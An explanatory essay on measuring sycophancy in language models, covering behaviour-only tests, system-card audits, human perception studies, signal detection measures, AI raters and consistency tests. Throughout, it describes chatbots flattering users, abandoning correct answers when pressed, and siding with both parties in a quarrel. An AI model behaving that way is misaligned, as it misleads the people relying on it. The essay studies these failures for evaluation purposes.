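After withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model. Researchers disagree about what such a test should measure. Many test only the model's behaviour, without human users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that a claim of sycophancy needs evidence of how people perceive the model. Others, including Naveed and Fain, think evaluations should combine measures of the model's reliability, users' perceptions and the outcomes of using it.

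### Testing the model without users

Batzner and colleagues reviewed studies that measure sycophancy and found five main approaches:

| Approach | What researchers do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | Describe the user to the model and see whether its answers shift to suit that person | Some adaptation is ordinary personalisation |
| Direct questioning | Ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model drops a correct answer | The model may simply be unstable |
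| Misleading keywords | Put misleading terms in a question and see whether the answer changes | Real users rarely write such questions |
| Misleading images | Show a picture with a false statement about it and see whether the model agrees | Other failures could produce the same result |
| AI-based evaluation | Have a second model judge the answers | The judge has biases of its own |

The best argument for testing behaviour alone is that it is cheap and repeatable. A developer can put the same questions to every version of a model and compare the results. Such tests also avoid users' bias. Most of the students repairing programs in Bo and colleagues' study never mentioned that one chatbot was sycophantic, and people can't report in a questionnaire what they failed to notice. Dropping a correct answer because a user objected is also a fault, whether or not the user liked the change.

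AI companies publish results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated audit with about 3,200 sessions for each model. In each session, one AI model sets up a scenario, often by playing the user, and another scores the transcript on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Including contrition makes sense because a chatbot that apologises for a correct answer is also deferring to the user.

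Anthropic scores warmth, condescension and a discouraging tone separately. Without those scores, a developer could reduce sycophancy by making a model rude and see only an improvement. Opus 5 was slightly more condescending than the models Anthropic compared it with. People who tried it before release had also complained of condescension, but such informal feedback is hard to compare between models. Anthropic also reports that when users pressed Opus 5 to accept something it could recognise as incorrect, it gave in more often than two of the company's other recent models and less often than the rest.

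OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a score for emotional reliance among users under 18. The score reflects how well the model follows OpenAI's standards for teenagers, which include not presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. It doesn't measure whether teenagers become attached to the model.

Both companies' tests show what a model does in a difficult conversation, but they can't show how much its behaviour affects people. An AI judge might give two replies the same sycophancy score even though users recognise one as sycophantic and act on the other.

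### Evidence of human perception

In ordinary English, sycophancy means flattering someone to win their favour. Batzner and colleagues argue that researchers who test a model without people have no evidence about users' favour. If a model drops a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", it may be deferring to the user, or it may change its answers after almost any interruption. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more specific name for the result of such a test, such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment". Lim and Lee, whose work they reviewed, had already replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions of a 2024 paper.

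None of the studies in the review measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. One used crowdworkers, but asked them about the model's overall performance. Several groups, including Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues, have since studied users directly, so this gap is smaller than it was in early 2025.

The advice about names seems sound, although researchers can partly solve the problem without users. They could compare how often a model drops a correct answer after "Are you sure?" and after a neutral request to repeat the answer. If the two rates are equal, deference to the user is a poor explanation for the changes.

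It is less clear that a claim of sycophancy should always require human perception. Batzner and colleagues don't specify whether perception means recognising flattery, which would exclude flattery that nobody notices, or feeling pleased, which would include a great many good answers. Users' reactions also can't show why a model behaves as it does. Evidence that a model flatters because flattery won approval has to come from its training.

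### Why liking can't count as sycophancy

Suppose users rated how much they liked each answer, and an evaluation counted high ratings as a sign of sycophancy. The woman with chest pains might very much like a reply that called her symptoms frightening and told her to see a doctor now. That reply would do badly on the evaluation even though it was kind and correct. A curt reply with the same advice would do better, and so might a curt reply with bad advice.

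Average liking can't separate these cases because people like answers for both good and bad reasons. It is more informative to measure how much liking an answer shifts people's judgement of it when its accuracy stays the same. This requires correct and wrong answers, each in a pleasant and a plain form.

Imagine an experiment in which researchers prepare answers to factual questions, half of them correct and half wrong, and write two versions of each. The plain version gives the answer and the reasons for it. The validating version makes the same claims but also praises the user for asking such a thoughtful question. Each participant sees only one version of an answer and says whether they accept it as correct. The results below are invented:

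| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Validating | 88% | 70% | 0.65 | −0.85 |

Validation raises acceptance of correct answers by 8 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 30. The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The formulas are

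$$d' = z(p_{\text{correct}}) - z(p_{\text{wrong}}), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\frac{z(p_{\text{correct}}) + z(p_{\text{wrong}})}{2}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that people accept. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

The value $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") measures discrimination. It is zero when people accept correct and wrong answers equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion measures readiness to accept. A negative value means people lean towards accepting answers, and a more negative value means a stronger lean.

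Users in the example became both more lenient and less discerning. If validation had only made them more lenient, $d'$ would have stayed at 1.09 and, with the criterion at −0.85, they would have accepted about 92% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones. They actually accepted fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than that.

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other would confuse leniency with the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The gap is 40 points for the plain answers, and it would have been 30 points for users who had become more lenient but were just as good at telling answers apart. The formulas for $d'$ and the criterion avoid this problem if the apparent truth of correct answers and that of wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. Researchers can test that assumption by also asking participants how confident they are.

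Leniency can improve people's judgements when most answers are correct. When half the answers are correct, people in the example judge 70% of the plain answers rightly and 59% of the validating ones. If 95% were correct, they would judge 79% of the plain answers rightly and 85% of the validating ones, because they would seldom be wrong to accept an answer. Validation would still increase the number of wrong answers they accept, from 2 to 3.5 in every 100 answers. An evaluation that reports only the share of correct judgements could therefore make validation look harmful or helpful, depending on how many wrong answers the researchers included.

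### Combining the model's behaviour with its effect on users

The experiment shows what validation does to users, but not how often a particular model validates them. A developer needs both. Let $e$ be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and $v$ the share of those wrong answers that validate the user. Using the invented acceptance rates, the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted is

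$$e\,[\,0.70v + 0.40(1-v)\,]$$

Suppose users accept 70% of wrong answers that validate them and 40% of other wrong answers. If 10% of model A's answers are wrong and 80% of those are validating, users accept a wrong answer 6.4% of the time. If 12% of model B's answers are wrong but only 20% of those are validating, the figure is about 5.5%. An accuracy test would favour model A, although model B misleads users less often.

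This is the best argument for measuring behaviour, feelings and outcomes together. An automated test can estimate $e$ and $v$, but measuring the acceptance rates requires human participants. The calculation assumes that validation affects users equally whatever the model or subject, which is probably not quite true. People may be harder to sway about their own job than about tax law, so researchers would have to estimate the effect separately for different kinds of question.

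Users' feelings help explain the acceptance rates, although they aren't part of the formula. If people accept more wrong answers without enjoying them more, the developer should look for another cause, such as wording that sounds more certain.

### Separating ease of reading from accuracy

Validating answers are usually longer than plain ones, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can make an answer more believable. Researchers could add neutral sentences to the plain versions to make the lengths similar. They should also ask participants how easy each answer was to read, since an answer's fluency, as well as its praise, might raise its ratings.

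Evaluators must also establish which answers are correct, preferably by judging one fact at a time, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. To judge whether a summary is complete, for example, they can mark whether it contains each fact from a reference summary, and a program can add up the marks. This is more reliable than asking how complete the summary seems on a scale of 1 to 5. But it can't measure coherence, because checking facts separately doesn't show how well the text connects them.

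The evaluators who establish accuracy should therefore see isolated facts, but the participants whose reactions researchers are studying should see whole answers, because isolating the facts would remove the presentation that the experiment is meant to test.

Elangovan and colleagues suggest other precautions that would help here. Researchers should shuffle the order of answers, because people rely too much on whatever they see first. When comparing two models, they should also vary which one appears as A and which as B. They should include some questions with known answers to identify evaluators who don't understand the subject.

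Asking users to rate some answers twice would show how much their ratings vary by chance. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item even after a short interval. People rate very good and very bad items most consistently, so small differences near the middle of a scale deserve the most suspicion.

### Checking, reliance and regret

Accepting an answer in a survey has no consequences, so an evaluation should also record what people do, including how often they open sources. If $d'$ falls and people check less, the result fits the view that they rely on a good feeling instead of checking. If $d'$ falls but they check just as often, validation may have changed how they interpret what they find.

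To measure reliance, researchers could compare participants' answers before and after the chatbot replies, as Carro did, and pay them for getting the final one right. They should measure whether participants switch to the chatbot's answer when it is correct and keep their own when it is wrong. Counting every switch as a success would also reward a chatbot for persuading people of wrong answers.

An evaluation could also measure delayed regret. Researchers would tell participants which answers were wrong, then ask a week later whether they regretted relying on the chatbot and whether they would choose it again. Because almost anyone might regret following a wrong answer, researchers should compare people who followed a validating wrong answer with people who followed a plain one. Greater regret after validation would suggest that users didn't think the pleasant tone was worth it.

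Measuring regret has its own biases. People who know how things turned out may exaggerate how obvious the mistake was, and those who regret the experience most may not return for the follow-up. Researchers also can't leave someone believing a dangerous medical claim for a week, so this measure suits questions where a mistake does little harm.

### Why mediation analysis can't prove that feeling was the cause

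If validation makes people enjoy an answer more and also makes them more likely to believe it, that doesn't prove they believed it because they enjoyed it. Researchers often test this kind of explanation with mediation analysis, which Sun and Wang used to link flattery, perceived authenticity and trust.

In its simplest form, the analysis estimates how much validation raises enjoyment ($a$), and how much perceived accuracy rises with each extra point of enjoyment among people who saw the same version ($b$). It then attributes

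$$a \times b$$

points of the rise in perceived accuracy to enjoyment. The researchers randomly choose who receives validation, so they have good evidence for $a$. They don't randomly choose who enjoys an answer, so $b$ is only a correlation and has all the usual problems of one.

For example, suppose that validation raises enjoyment by one point on a seven-point scale but enjoyment has no effect on belief. Participants who already believe the claim rate the answer as more accurate, and they also enjoy it more because it agrees with them. Among people who saw the same version, those who enjoyed it one point more might therefore rate its accuracy 0.4 points higher on average. The estimated effect through enjoyment would then be 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points, although the true effect is zero.

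Asking about enjoyment before accuracy doesn't solve this, because people may have judged the answer before they reached either question. That order might even create a link between the two responses, as asking about dating first did in the happiness survey.

A better approach is to change how people feel in several different ways. In one condition, the chatbot could praise the user's handwriting in an uploaded note, which is pleasant but has no bearing on whether the chatbot's claims are true. In another, it could give a funny answer. If each change raised both enjoyment and belief, while equally long additions that nobody enjoyed did not, it would be more plausible that the feeling caused the belief. It still wouldn't be certain, because participants might infer from the humour or praise that the chatbot was unusually capable.

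### Replacing human raters with AI

Human studies are slow, so researchers have tried giving AI models the same questionnaires. In Study 4 of their work on the Social Sycophancy Scale, Rehani and colleagues gave three AI models all 838 conversations with flattering or challenging chatbots. The material for Studies 2 and 3 had come from this same set. The models scored each chatbot on the same eight statements, without being told that they were rating an AI.

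This table shows the gap between the flattering and challenging chatbots in standard deviations:

| Rater | Overall | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Study 2) | 2.32 | 2.17 | 1.85 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 3.53 | 3.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.77 | 4.12 | 4.61 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.09 | 4.56 | 5.00 | 3.56 |

Rehani and colleagues conclude that AI raters can do what human raters do, and at scale. The AI raters did separate flattering chatbots from challenging ones very reliably, which makes them useful for finding heavy flattery in thousands of conversations. But giving the two kinds scores that are further apart than people's scores doesn't make them better substitutes for people. A rater who gave every flattering chatbot a 5 and nearly every challenging one a 1 would produce an even larger gap, but those scores would poorly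 reflect how people see the chatbots.

Part of the difference comes from how the gap is calculated. Each person rated one conversation, so the spread in human scores includes disagreements between strict and generous raters. Each AI model rated every conversation, which removes that source of variation. The AI raters also used more of the scale, and their average scores for the two chatbots differed by 2.0 to 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for people. If the AI scores had been as spread out as the human ones, the overall gaps would have been about 3.4 to 4.0 standard deviations, still well above the human figure.

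The results for excitement are the most worrying. People rated the challenging chatbot nearly as excited as the flattering one, at 3.51 and 3.93 out of 5 on average, while GPT-4 gave them 2.76 and 4.92. The AI raters may have picked up real signs of excitement that people overlooked, or they may have shown something like a halo effect, in which recognising a flatterer raised its scores on every statement. Either way, a developer who relied on them would misjudge how people react. Readers trusted chatbots more when they seemed excited and less when they seemed obsequious, so AI raters that give both qualities almost the same score can't predict whether a new model will gain or lose trust.

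Each AI model in the study rated each conversation only once, so it's unclear how stable its ratings are. The paper's methods section names the three models in the table, but its discussion names older or smaller versions from the same companies, which makes the result harder to reproduce. Because the conversations came from chatbots with opposite instructions, the study doesn't show how AI raters handle the milder flattery of an ordinary chatbot.

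A fairer test would average many readers' scores for each conversation and measure how closely an AI rater's score matched that average. Elangovan and colleagues point out that such tests are circular, because researchers need trustworthy human ratings before they can decide whether AI ratings can replace human ones. Even an AI rater that matched the average perfectly would reflect only how onlookers see a conversation, not how it seems to the person being flattered.

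### Matters without a correct answer

The design with correct and wrong answers doesn't work for most personal advice, because nobody can say for certain which replies are wrong. Researchers can still test for consistency, for example by presenting the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each person's side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 quarrels. Their ordinary assistant told both people that they weren't in the wrong in 25% of the quarrels, and their most sycophantic one did so in 63%. The ideal figure isn't necessarily zero, because sometimes neither person is to blame. But both assistants were given the same quarrels, so the difference between them must come from their instructions.

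A study with people could extend this test by giving two groups the same written quarrel, asking each group to take a different side, and letting them discuss it with the same assistant. If both groups became more convinced that the other person was mainly to blame, researchers could conclude that the assistant had made at least one group more wrong, without having to decide which.

Consistency tests also work for feedback, even on poems, whose quality may be a matter of taste, because a user's liking a poem doesn't make it better. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. When the user claimed to like the work, the ordinary assistant's feedback was more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65% for the assistant told to be objective. If the remark made no difference, the figure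 should be about 50%.

A model can pass both tests and still give bad advice, for example by telling everyone to end their relationships. Advice often includes checkable claims, such as what a tenancy agreement allows, which researchers can score separately. For the rest, they could ask users some weeks later what they did and how it turned out. They could also ask whether users had considered the other person's point of view. These measures depend partly on values, so researchers should say in advance which outcomes they count as good.

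### Cost

Running the invented experiment once would not cost much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $d'$ from 1.09 to 0.65, researchers would need about 320 judgements of each of the four kinds of answer, or roughly 160 people judging eight answers each. Rehani and colleagues paid £1.80 for 10 to 12 minutes, and at that rate the payments would total about £290.

The full cost would be much higher. Judgements from the same person tend to be similar, so the study would need more people than calculated here. An effect half as large would require about four times as many judgements. Recording how people check answers takes longer than asking for a rating, and follow-ups require further payments. Someone also has to write and verify the answers.

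A developer comparing many versions of a model can't run a full human study on each one. It could run automated tests on every version and occasional human studies to estimate how strongly the behaviours in those tests affect users. A new human study would be most valuable when a model's style changes noticeably, because the earlier estimates might no longer apply.

### When a measured feeling becomes a target

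An evaluation that measures users' feelings could encourage the sycophancy it is meant to detect. If a company rewards its teams for raising users' satisfaction, those teams may end up training models to flatter. Using the same ratings for training and testing adds to the risk, as may have happened with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o.

Other measures would also fail if developers pursued them alone. A model could lower its sycophancy score by contradicting people who are right. Scoring disagreement with correct users would reveal this. A warning on every answer could make users less likely to accept mistakes, but they would probably reject more correct answers too. Reporting $d'$ together with the criterion would reveal that effect.

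Developers can reduce the risk by keeping tests separate from training. Anthropic reports that its alignment evaluations for Opus 5 don't share prompts or detailed scenarios with the model's training, except where noted. A study with users would need the same separation, with new questions and participants who haven't rated answers for training. Researchers could then use enjoyment to help diagnose why people accept mistakes, without it becoming a score that developers try to raise. Delayed regret would be harder to exploit than immediate liking, because the model would have to satisfy people who had since learned the truth. However, developers would have to wait weeks for the results.
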